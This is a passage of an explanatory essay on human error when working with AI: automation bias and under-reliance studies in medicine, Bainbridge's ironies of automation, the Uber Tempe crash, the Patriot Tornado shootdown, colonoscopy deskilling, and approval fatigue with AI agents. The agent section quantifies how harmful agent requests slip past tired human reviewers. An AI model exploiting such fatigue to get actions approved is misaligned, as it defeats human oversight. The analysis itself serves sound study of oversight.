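Nobody in the experiment read the mammograms without suggestions, an important gap that the researchers acknowledged, according to the trade magazine Diagnostic Imaging. Some of the twelve may have been so hard to grade that readers would have got them wrong anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, also warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the AI was simulated.

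In a later experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers checked 20 brain scans for bulges in the arteries, with and without AI. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called the scan unremarkable in 63 per cent of readings without AI and 23 per cent with it. The share fell from 60 to 47 per cent for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 per cent for very experienced readers.

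Experience seems to protect people less well when the AI fails to flag a problem. Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from the British breast screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 cases without AI and, six weeks later, the same cases with a commercial AI product that marked suspicious regions. In 14 cases, the product had missed a cancer. The readers recognised a median of 71 per cent of those cancers without the AI, but only 39 per cent with it. In another 14 cases, the product had marked healthy tissue, yet the readers did better with the AI, correctly clearing 39 per cent of these patients compared with 21 per cent without it.

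So these experienced readers resisted the AI's false alarms but were badly misled when it failed to mark a cancer. One plausible reason is that readers can inspect a mark and dismiss it, but nothing draws their attention to a cancer the AI has missed. The study was small, and every reader did the unaided round first. The researchers had also packed the test with cases that the AI got wrong, so the results don't predict how many cancers a screening programme would miss. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the team advises suppliers to reduce missed cancers without adding more marks. Cases with four or more marks took a median of 34 seconds to read, against 25 seconds for those with none.

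### Wrong advice from language models

A language model gives doctors reasons as well as an answer, and they can choose whether to consult it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included critical evaluation of its output. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For 22 of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately inserted errors into three of the six recommendations.

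Physicians with the unaltered advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the altered advice scored 73.3 per cent, an adjusted difference of 14 points. The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 per cent of cases in the first group and 76.1 per cent in the second. The effect was probably larger on physicians who read a wrong recommendation. Half of the second group's recommendations were sound, and only about 70 per cent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. The trial had no group working without AI, so it does not show whether wrong advice is worse than none.

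A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, used a similar design with 72 physicians and ChatGPT-5.1, whose advice was again deliberately wrong in three of six cases. Half the physicians also saw two cues: ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, and a coloured traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three other models. Physicians with the cues scored 7.6 points higher (95 per cent confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The benchmark result could correct an exaggerated view of ChatGPT, and the traffic light could prompt a check of a doubtful case, but the trial can't separate these effects because the physicians saw both cues together.

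Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested CORA, a system they built to search medical documents and answer with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions. For each question, they then saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether the sources supported the answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. They corrected 110 wrong answers but changed 23 right ones to wrong ones.

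The paper's counts make it possible to work out the terms of the accuracy formula. CORA's answer was right in 644 of the 736 decisions, so a is 0.875. The physicians ended up right in 577 of those 644 (s = 0.90) and in 31 of the other 92 (d = 0.34). The formula then gives

0.875 × 0.90 + 0.125 × 0.34 ≈ 0.83,

which matches the measured accuracy. CORA made them better than they were alone, yet they would have scored 87.5 per cent by accepting all its answers. Where CORA was wrong, 48 of the 92 first answers were right, so its advice cut their accuracy on those questions from 52 to 34 per cent.

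Physicians were much more likely to change their answers when they thought a citation supported CORA's. When CORA was right and the physician had been wrong, physicians adopted its answer 77 per cent of the time if they thought a citation supported it, and 34 per cent if they didn't. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, physicians kept their own answer in 8 of 23 cases if they thought a citation supported CORA's, and in 23 of 25 if they didn't. The researchers did not assign citations at random, so question difficulty could explain part of the difference. The number of wrong answers was also small.

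### Algorithm aversion and neglected advice

Other people reject an algorithm's advice even when it is better than their own judgment. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave this tendency its name. In its experiments, people chose whether to tie their pay to the forecasts of a statistical algorithm or those of a human forecaster. Those who had first watched the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even when they had seen it beat the human. The paper found that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake.

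Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked whether some mistakes put people off more than others. In their study, 577 American adults watched an AI tool make ten attempts to draw diagrams from written instructions. Depending on the group, one, three or five attempts failed, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for chances to use the tool themselves, earning $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

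Under the bidding rules, participants did best by bidding what they thought the tool was worth. A computer drew a random price, and participants who had bid at least that much paid that price and used the tool. Someone who thought the tool had a 90 per cent chance of success should therefore bid 0.9 × $0.50 = $0.45. The bid should be $0.35 for a 70 per cent chance and $0.25 for a 50 per cent chance.

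As expected, more errors reduced use, with average bids falling from $0.27 after one failure to $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five. Failures on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than failures on hard ones ($0.23 against $0.25, p = 0.16), although the researchers had expected them to be more alarming. However, in a follow-up analysis of participants who rarely or never read about AI, those who had seen five failures on easy diagrams bid less than those who had seen five on hard ones.

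Bids were also lower than the tool's record would justify, and the gap was widest where the tool had done best. If its success rate had carried over, the tool would have been worth $0.20 less in the last group than in the first, but bids fell by only $0.06. This looks like under-reliance, but participants had to write their own instructions for the tool and may have doubted their own skill more than the AI's. People who dislike risk also bid low. Because everyone saw at least one failure, the experiment can't show how much a first error reduces trust in a system that had seemed perfect.

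Doctors also neglect good advice from AI. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 101 American generalist physicians wrote treatment plans for cases based on real requests for a specialist's opinion. Each physician handled two cases without AI, two with GPT-5.4 available, and two with any resource they liked. Access to AI improved their plans, but physicians with AI still scored below the leading models working alone.

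The chat records help explain why. Physicians who used the AI exchanged messages with it fewer than twice per case on average, and they often left out appropriate steps that GPT-5.4 had suggested. If they had added all of its suggestions to their own plans, including the bad ones, they would have scored higher than they actually did and higher than GPT-5.4. Some of this apparent under-reliance may come from the scoring, which rewards complete plans and usually counts a step as omitted if the physician implied it but did not write it down. A busy doctor might also leave out routine advice to patients because it seems too obvious to mention.

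### Errors about AI or errors with AI

Suppose two radiologists each accept a wrong all-clear from the same software. The first believes that the software misses one cancer in a thousand, when it misses one in ten. She has overrated the system, which is an error about AI. The second knows the true figure and knows that her hospital expects her to read every scan herself, but she wants to finish early and signs without looking. She has no false belief, but she fails in the work she shares with the software, which is an error with AI. It is also a violation, because she knew the rule.

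The same test applies to under-reliance. A doctor who rejects good advice because he underestimates the system makes an error about AI. If he knows the system is good but never opens it because logging in takes three minutes, he makes an error with AI. Both errors can occur together, since people who overrate a system have less reason to check it.

Automation bias is therefore a pattern of behaviour that either kind of error can produce. Both radiologists signed the same wrong report, so their final answers alone don't show which error each one made. To tell the errors apart, an experiment has to measure what people believe about the system and, separately, whether they check it.

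| Experiment | Measure of belief | Measure of checking |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Asked readers how accurate the AI seemed | None |
| Anthis and colleagues | Bids for use of the tool | None, as participants saw no results before bidding |
| Taib and colleagues | None reported | Eye tracking |
| Chanda and colleagues | Judgments of whether citations supported each answer | Everyone had to assess the citations |

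The experiment by Anthis and colleagues is the best test of belief because participants had no output to check when they bid. Careless checking therefore can't explain a bid that is too high or too low, though attitudes to risk or doubts about one's own skill could.

Eye tracking showed that, on the cancers the AI missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points a second with the AI and 0.47 without it. That is a drop of about 6 per cent, while the share of cancers they recognised fell by almost half. Readers evidently hadn't stopped looking, so reduced searching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Some may have seen the cancer but decided it was harmless because the AI hadn't flagged it. Eye tracking can't confirm this, because it doesn't show what a reader concluded.

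The CORA study comes closest to separating the two. Its counts imply that physicians gave up 17 right answers when CORA gave a wrong one. In 15 of these cases, they had just judged that a citation supported CORA's answer. Because they had checked, at least as far as the study required, these 15 look more like errors about AI than errors with AI. But a source can support a wrong answer, for example if it is out of date. A physician who read such a source correctly made an error of medical judgment without holding a false belief about the output.

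Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that pilots who felt accountable for how they used automation double-checked it more often and made fewer errors. This suggests that some of the other pilots' errors came from not checking. However, the researchers' attempt to make pilots more accountable had no significant effect, so more conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check the automation.

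A better experiment would separately vary what radiologists believe about the AI's accuracy and how long its suggestions take to check. Researchers could tell half the radiologists the AI's true accuracy, and give half of each group a much quicker way to check its suggestions. If learning the true accuracy was enough to remove most of the over-reliance, the radiologists had been making errors about AI. If it made little difference but quicker checking did, they had mostly been making errors with AI.

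### When following wrong advice is reasonable

Someone who follows a system that is usually right will sometimes follow it when it is wrong. Critics of research on automation bias can object that this is rational and looks like bias only in hindsight.

Some studies are vulnerable to this objection because of how they count automation bias. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* was a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging. It recorded automation bias whenever a trainee's answer matched the AI's wrong suggestion, so a trainee who would have made the same mistake alone also counted as biased. Comparing the results with unaided readings solves that problem but doesn't show that following the AI was a bad policy.

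Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2020), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, worked out when following is rational. A person can either accept the AI's advice, which is right with probability p, or do the task alone, which succeeds with probability h and costs λ in time and effort. A right decision is worth 1 and a wrong one costs β. Accepting has an expected value of p − (1 − p)β, and doing the task alone has an expected value of h − (1 − h)β − λ. Accepting is at least as good when

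p ≥ h − λ / (1 + β).

Suppose that a radiologist working alone is right 95 per cent of the time and that the effort of reading a scan counts as a loss of 0.2. If an error counts as a loss of 1, the threshold for accepting advice is 0.95 − 0.2 / 2 = 0.85, and she should accept advice that is right 90 per cent of the time. If an error counts as a loss of 19, the threshold rises to 0.95 − 0.2 / 20 = 0.94, and she should read the scan herself. The formula also predicts that people will defer more when checking is harder. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, treats this tendency as a feature of automation bias.

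The mammography experiment supports the objection. A reader who recognised that the first ten suggestions were all correct could reasonably estimate the system's accuracy at about 92 per cent (11/12, by a standard rule for estimating from a short record). Readers graded only about 80 per cent of mammograms correctly even when shown the right suggestion, so they probably did no better alone. On that evidence, accepting a suggestion was more likely to give the right grade than judging alone. Accepting every suggestion would also have been the better policy in the forty test cases for all but the very experienced readers, because it would have scored 70 per cent.

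But p in the formula is the probability that the advice is right in this particular case, and a system's average accuracy is only a starting point for estimating it. A pilot whose instruments contradict the automated aid has specific evidence that the aid is wrong, and ignoring that evidence is an error however good the aid's record is. The very experienced radiologists correctly graded nearly half of the mammograms that came with wrong suggestions, so at least some of the images contained usable evidence against the AI.

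A reasonable belief can also be false. The reader who estimated 92 per cent drew a sensible conclusion from the evidence, but the later suggestions were right only 70 per cent of the time. The estimate was still an error about AI, because the standard for such errors is the facts about the system, though few people would blame the reader for it.

The burden of checking advice, λ, and the harm from an error, β, may also fall on different people. A doctor does the checking, but her patient suffers most of the harm. If she counts only the harm to herself, she will use too small a value of β and accept too much advice. Her choice may be rational for her and still fall short of the standard her patients are entitled to expect.

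Finally, a person may have the job of checking the AI. If a hospital wants an independent second reading, a radiologist who agrees with the software because it is usually right does not provide one, even if she is likely to be correct each time. By the standard of that job, she has made an error with AI. The accuracy formula may show that the hospital would get better results by dividing the work differently. That would be a reason for the hospital to change her job, but it would not justify her skipping the check without telling anyone.

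A doctor who follows wrong advice from an AI system has made no error if she judged the system's reliability correctly, had no sign that this case was different, had no duty to check, and could expect too little benefit from checking to justify the effort, even considering the risk to the patient. The advice was an AI error, and the doctor was merely unlucky, like one who discharges a low-risk patient who then relapses.

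## Failures of monitoring, approval and handover

People can understand an AI system well and still fail at the work it leaves to them. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) explained why, using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave the rest to a human operator, who usually has to watch the automatic system for faults and take over when one occurs. People are bad at watching a machine that rarely goes wrong, and long periods of watching leave them badly prepared to take over.

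### Watching and taking over

Vigilance experiments going back to 1950 found that even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display on which very little happens. Bainbridge concluded that the monitoring has to be automated with an alarm, but then somebody must notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If a company installed a computer because it makes better and faster decisions than people, an operator also can't check each decision as it happens, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable.

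Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. Someone who has only watched for a long time may have become a beginner again, and has to take over just when the process is behaving oddly. That person also lacks a feel for what has been going on. Operators of manually controlled plants would come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but someone responding to an alarm has no time to do so. Automatic control can also hide a fault by compensating for it until it is too large to control.

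Bainbridge's "final irony" was that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get so little practice. She thought a person could shut down a process by hand if it could safely keep running for several minutes. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. She argued that a plant should not be built if nobody could provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

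### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with Uber's own driving software. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds before the crash from the car's data and footage from an inward-facing camera. The table is based on the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

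| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Safety driver |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | | Looks down towards the bottom of the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object that will stay still | Still looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Still looking down |
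| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, soon predicted to travel along the next lane | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Returns to "unknown object", partly in the car's path, and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Classifies her as a bicycle directly ahead, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up at about 1 second |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | |
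| 0.02 | Disengages | Takes the steering wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The software detected Herzberg early enough but, because of errors in the AI itself, never correctly predicted her path. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it kept treating a person walking steadily across the road as a new object. Uber also had not designed it to account for people crossing away from a crosswalk, although the company clearly knew that people did this, because it trained its safety drivers to look out for them.

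Uber suppressed braking because it feared that false alarms could make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision required braking harder or more suddenly than set limits allowed, the software waited a second while it checked the hazard or the driver took control. It did not alert the driver when this second began. If the hazard remained, the software braked as hard as Uber allowed, but only if that would prevent the collision altogether. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gently. Uber had therefore given the driver the part of the job that needed the fastest response, the reverse of what Bainbridge had recommended.

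An attentive driver could probably have done that job. The NTSB calculated that someone watching the road would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond in time to prevent the crash. Its estimate seems cautious. At 44 mph (19.7 metres a second) and with the hardest braking the road allowed (about 9 metres per second squared), the stopping distance is

19.7² / (2 × 9) ≈ 21.5 metres,

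which the car would cover in about 1.1 seconds at full speed. But that calculation leaves no time to notice and react, and Vasquez looked up only about one second before impact.

The alert came a fifth of a second before the crash, much too late to help. Nineteen minutes earlier, the software had warned Vasquez that it was disengaging, and she had taken control three seconds later.

### A broken rule and the conditions behind it

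Vasquez had looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, or nearly 11 minutes. On the same stretch of road one lap earlier, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. Her video-streaming account was playing a television programme throughout the trip. Uber banned phone use at the wheel, so if she was watching the programme, her conduct was a violation as well as an error with AI.

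The NTSB called Vasquez's distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the poor monitoring that develops when people supervise an automated system. It noted that people get worse at detecting failures as failures become rarer. Vasquez had completed the 11-mile route 73 times in autonomous mode, and may well have come to expect that little would happen if she looked away. Tiring attention is a weaker explanation, because the habit didn't begin after half an hour of watching. The camera recorded her handling something in the console before the car had left for the public road.

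Several of Uber's decisions made such a lapse more likely or more dangerous:

- **One driver instead of two.** Until autumn 2017, a second employee sat in the passenger seat, following the car's path and recording unusual events. Uber gave this work to the driver, along with a tablet to simplify it, so that it could run more test cars.
- **No second braking system.** Volvo's own collision warning and emergency braking turned off whenever Uber's software was driving. In Volvo's simulations, its system avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.
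- **Little supervision.** Uber had cameras pointing at its drivers but rarely reviewed the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings.

Volvo's simulations assumed ideal sensors, but a British closed-course test with a dummy and a bicycle also found that the standard car would stop or slow greatly. Uber had a technical reason for turning Volvo's system off, because the two sets of radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritize between competing commands. After the crash, Uber changed the frequency of its own radars and kept Volvo's braking on, which suggests that a competent team could have solved at least part of the problem earlier.

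The NTSB, which does not assign legal blame, named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight and failure to address complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. Prosecutors charged her with negligent homicide in 2020, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Prosecutors had declined to charge Uber, according to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*. Some critics would say she was in a "moral crumple zone", the position of someone blamed for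 a system they had little control over.

Her lawyers said that the programme was playing on her personal phone on the passenger seat, but that she was looking at a messaging application for Uber staff on a work phone on her knee. She had earlier told investigators that she was using the car's tablet, but its records showed no interaction. If the lawyers were right, Uber's working arrangements may have helped distract her from the road. She would still have failed to monitor the car, but the case for blaming her alone would be weaker.

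### Losing track of the mode

Many automated systems have several modes, or operating states, in which the same action or silence means different things. Mode confusion is acting as though a system were in one mode when it is in another. A person can know exactly what each mode does and still lose track of which one is on. When this happens during shared work, it is best classed as an error with AI, though it is close to an error about AI because it involves a false belief.

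Uber's test car shows how a design can make this error easy. Volvo's emergency braking worked when a person was driving but was disabled when Uber's software took over. A driver who switched between the two many times a day could forget which protection was active, though nothing suggests that Vasquez did. The one-second hold on braking was even harder to track because the driver got no signal that it had begun.

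On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado aircraft returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) concluded that the aircraft's identification system, which should have replied automatically to signals from friendly forces, had a fault. The most likely cause was a power failure, and the cockpit did not display every such failure. The navigator had checked that the switches were in the right position. Procedures existed for flying without the system, but the crew had no reason to use them because they could not have known it had stopped working.

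### One minute to approve a missile

The Patriot crew were alert, trained and following their rules. Their system applied programmed criteria rather than learning from examples as modern AI does. It classified the descending Tornado as a missile that homes in on radar and displayed a symbol showing the missile coming straight at them. The crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire.

A person's approval is most useful when that person has information the machine lacks, and this crew had very little. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they couldn't see the wider picture of aircraft in the area. They also lacked the codes for a second identification method that all coalition aircraft used. The aircraft's failure to reply to the first method was already one of the criteria for classifying it as a missile, so that failure could not independently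 confirm the classification.

The British board of inquiry also criticised the criteria, which covered anti-radar missiles from around the world rather than those Iraq was known to have. Crews had learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But waiting would have been dangerous if the missile had been real.

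The US inquiry concluded that the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and within procedures, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). Judged by the purpose of air defence, the shot was still an error with AI, because it destroyed a friendly aircraft. It was also close to a forced error, because the crew could have avoided it only by departing from their training. By contrast, Vasquez could have prevented the Tempe crash by following Uber's instructions.

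### Does using AI erode skill?

Bainbridge's claim about fading skills is harder to test, because researchers have to measure how well people perform without the machine after they have become used to it. Budzyń and colleagues tried this in a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. The AI marks possible growths on the screen. The researchers measured how often colonoscopies found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous.

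*Augmentation or erosion?* reports how often 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in colonoscopies performed without AI. They found them in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4 per cent) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4 per cent) in the three months after. The fall was 6 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points.

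The researchers hadn't randomly assigned doctors to use AI, so something else may have changed at the same time. Patients in the second period might have had fewer adenomas, perhaps because of the season or a change in who came for examination. A statistical adjustment that included patients' age and sex still linked exposure to AI with lower detection (odds ratio 0.69). But HMP Global Learning Network reports an odds ratio of 3.60 for patients aged 60 or over compared with younger ones. When a patient's characteristics matter that much, any important difference the researchers didn't measure could distort the result. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, also warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

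A later prospective trial found no clear loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* covered 5,013 colonoscopies by seven inexperienced and six experienced doctors. The inexperienced doctors' polyp detection rate was 31.9 per cent before they used AI, 39.5 per cent with it and 36.3 per cent without it afterwards. The difference between the two unaided rates could have been chance. The experienced doctors' unaided performance did not change significantly either. An editorial about another study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called its results "a reassuring signal".

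These results don't rule out a loss of skill, because 13 doctors are too few to exclude a modest decline and the trial used a different measure of detection. But unlike Bainbridge's operators, who stopped controlling the plant, the Polish doctors never stopped performing colonoscopies. Instead of losing ability, they may have searched the screen less actively after getting used to the AI's marks; Budzyń and colleagues suggested a negative effect on doctors' "behaviour". Such a habit might be easier to reverse than a lost skill, but the risk to a patient with a missed adenoma would be the same.

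### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents have brought monitoring and approval into ordinary office work. An agent may ask a person for permission before it changes a file, runs a command or sends a message, an arrangement known as having a human in the loop. After hundreds of harmless requests, people may begin to approve them without reading, a problem often called approval fatigue.

Suppose an agent makes 200 requests a day, one in every 1,000 is harmful, and its user catches half of the harmful ones. The number of harmful actions that get through is

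200 × (1 / 1,000) × 0.5 = 0.1 a day,

or one every ten days on average. Over thirty days, the chance that at least one gets through is about 95 per cent.

The user's experience can make the problem worse. If she wrongly refuses just 1 per cent of the harmless requests, then every ten days she refuses about 20 harmless requests and stops one harmful action. About 20 of every 21 refusals therefore delay harmless work, and she could reasonably conclude that she is being too cautious. She also has little time for each request, since spending two minutes on each would take more than six and a half hours a day.

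An approval rate is very weak evidence of whether people are paying attention. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 per cent of requests, someone who refuses only half of the harmful ones would approve 99.95 per cent, and someone who never reads them would approve 100 per cent. High approval rates may mean that users are careless or that agents rarely ask for anything harmful. To find out which, an employer would need to know how many harmful requests people approved.

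Agents can cause fatigue by asking people about things that don't matter. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) report that during an experiment at a US X-ray facility, an agent asked permission even to change a sample's name slightly. They recommend accepting low-risk decisions automatically and keeping human approval for safety-critical actions and matters of judgment.

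If 180 of the 200 daily requests were trivial and certainly harmless, the user could spend ten times as long on each of the other 20. If she then caught 90 per cent of the harmful requests, one harmful request would get through every fifty days instead of every ten. However, any harmful request that the software wrongly sorted as trivial would get no human review.

### Who made and caught the errors in the X-ray experiments

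Luthra and colleagues also examined how a person and a group of agents correct one another. One scientist directed a lead agent and several specialist agents through three sessions of X-ray measurements on films of tiny crystals, lasting more than 50 hours in total. The specialists ran the equipment, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and drew live charts. An AI system later went through the complete messages to find each corrected error, who had introduced it and who had caught it first. Added together, the counts from the three sessions give:

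| Participant | Share of messages | Errors introduced | Errors caught first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scientist | 17% | 21 (5%) | 57 (15%) |
| Lead agent | 69% | 190 (48%) | 176 (45%) |
| Specialist agents | 14% | 145 (37%) | 159 (41%) |
| Not identified | | 36 (9%) | |

The scientist made far fewer errors per message than the agents. But the scientist's messages were short and made up less than 1 per cent of the text, so the agents made fewer errors per word. Neither measure is fair, since the agents did most of the detailed work and the scientist set most of the direction.

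The scientist's errors were mostly slips, misread statuses and inaccurate estimates. They included naming the wrong data folder, giving a value ten times too large or too small, and saying that no data had been collected when files already existed. The last error fits Bainbridge's point that people who aren't directly running a process lose touch with its current state. Agents caught 19 of the scientist's 21 errors.

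The scientist often caught errors by looking at the results rather than the settings. In one case, the lead agent had confirmed that the smallest distance between measurements was 0.01 millimetres. The scientist noticed on a chart that the measurements were still 0.05 millimetres apart, and a specialist agent found and corrected the fault in the code. In another case, the scientist saw that the measurements were drifting towards the wrong crystal structure. Checking the code or the logs might not have revealed either problem.

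This scientist was busier than a safety driver waiting for a rare emergency, writing more than half of the messages that mainly put forward ideas or asked questions and making about a third of the decisions. Being busy may have kept the scientist's attention from fading, but the study had no passive observers for comparison. It covered one scientist, one facility and one type of agent. The counts also depend on an AI system's labels, although human and AI reviewers confirmed most of the sequences they checked. Above all, the audit could count only errors that somebody corrected, so the proportion that the scientist or the agents missed is unknown.

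### Is "team" the right word?

Researchers often call such arrangements human–AI teams, but they use the term loosely. Damacharla, Javaid and colleagues (2020), in *Common Metrics to Benchmark Human-Machine Teams (HMT)*, require only that at least one person and one machine share a set of goals. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sort 53 experimental papers into five quite different types of team and question whether findings from one type apply to another. They also find it unclear what separates an AI teammate from a tool.

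The word is partly justified. In the X-ray experiments, 59 to 68 per cent of corrections involved at least two participants, and about half of all decisions drew on another participant's contribution. Calling the agents tools would leave out much of this exchange. A fuller definition that Hughes and Habli quote requires complementary abilities, interdependence, communication, a common goal and trust, and the X-ray group seems to have had most of these.

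That definition omits responsibility, which matters most during a handover. A nurse who accepts a patient from a colleague takes on a duty to care for that patient, and the hospital can ask her to account for what she did. An agent can accept a task and report that it has finished, but it can't take on a duty in that sense. So Luthra and colleagues leave scientists responsible for evaluating the evidence.

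The word "team" therefore describes reasonably well how people and AI exchange information, but it is a poor guide to dividing duties between them. It can make handing a task to software seem like handing it to a colleague, even though the person still has to answer for the result. For example, when Uber went from two employees in the car to one, the tablet made it easier to record events, but a second employee might also have noticed that Vasquez was looking down and told her to watch the road.

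## When several errors combine: a school strike and a cloud outage

Most errors do no harm on their own. An outdated record injures nobody until someone acts on it, and acting on records without checking them usually causes no harm because most records are right. The Tempe crash happened only because software misjudged a pedestrian's path, a company had taken the second employee out of the car, and the driver was looking down. An investigator who can enter only one cause on a form will often pick the last error because it is closest to the harm.

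### Forced errors

Sometimes the last error was what Jonathan Kwik, a legal scholar who works on military AI, calls a forced error, meaning a person's error that earlier conditions in the system made nearly inevitable. The international lawyer Marta Bo has quoted the term.

An error is forced if another competent person in the same job, with the same information, time and authority, would almost certainly have made it. Suppose a bank clerk posts a new card to the address in a customer's file, but the customer reported a move months ago and a colleague never entered it. The clerk's error is forced, because any competent clerk would have posted the card to the same place. It would not be forced if the clerk's screen showed "address not confirmed since 2014" and the clerk had time to ring the customer.

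Almost anyone who makes an error can point to an earlier condition that made it more likely, usually haste. But a manager who set the deadline, or could have moved it, has a much weaker claim to have been forced into the error than a subordinate who had to meet the deadline.

### Why three checks can be little better than one

Organisations add checks so that one person's error does not become the next person's forced error. These checks are the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. If three checks each miss 10 per cent of errors and fail independently, so that an error that passes one is no more likely than any other to pass the next, only one error in 1,000 gets through all three. If they all miss the same errors because they rely on the same stale record, one in ten gets through, the same as with a single check.

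Most real arrangements fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that a stale record hides an error from every checker, and q the chance that a checker misses an error which the record would have revealed. Each check alone misses c + (1 − c)q of errors, and all three together miss

c + (1 − c)q³.

The table holds each check's own miss rate at 10 per cent and varies how much of it comes from the shared record.

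| Share of each check's misses that come from the shared record | Errors that pass all three checks |
| --- | --- |
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| A tenth | about 1 in 93 |
| Half | about 1 in 20 |
| All | 1 in 10 |

Even when the shared record accounts for only a tenth of each checker's misses, more than ten times as many errors get through as with independent checks. Adding a fourth check against the same record reduces the share of errors that get through only from 1 in 93 to 1 in 99. A fourth check that used another source, such as a recent photograph, and also missed 10 per cent of errors would cut it to about 1 in 930. Managers can easily overlook the difference, because the paperwork carries the same number of signatures either way.

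### The strike on the Minab school

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in south-east Iran. Teachers had heard the war had begun and were phoning parents to collect their children. Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths in war, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger.

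Iranian officials at first reported 168 dead, but in April the local prosecutor reduced the total to 156, including a six-month-old fetus. *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen, CNN, July) cites Iranian state media for 168 children and 14 adults, possibly because the old total was mistaken for the number of children. A UN fact-finding mission gives 157 dead, 123 of them children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). These figures match Airwars', so the two may not be separate counts.

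The United States has not formally accepted responsibility. But in March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible for a Tomahawk missile strike on the school, and that outdated targeting data might be the reason. The admiral in charge of US Central Command, the headquarters that ran the war, later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack.

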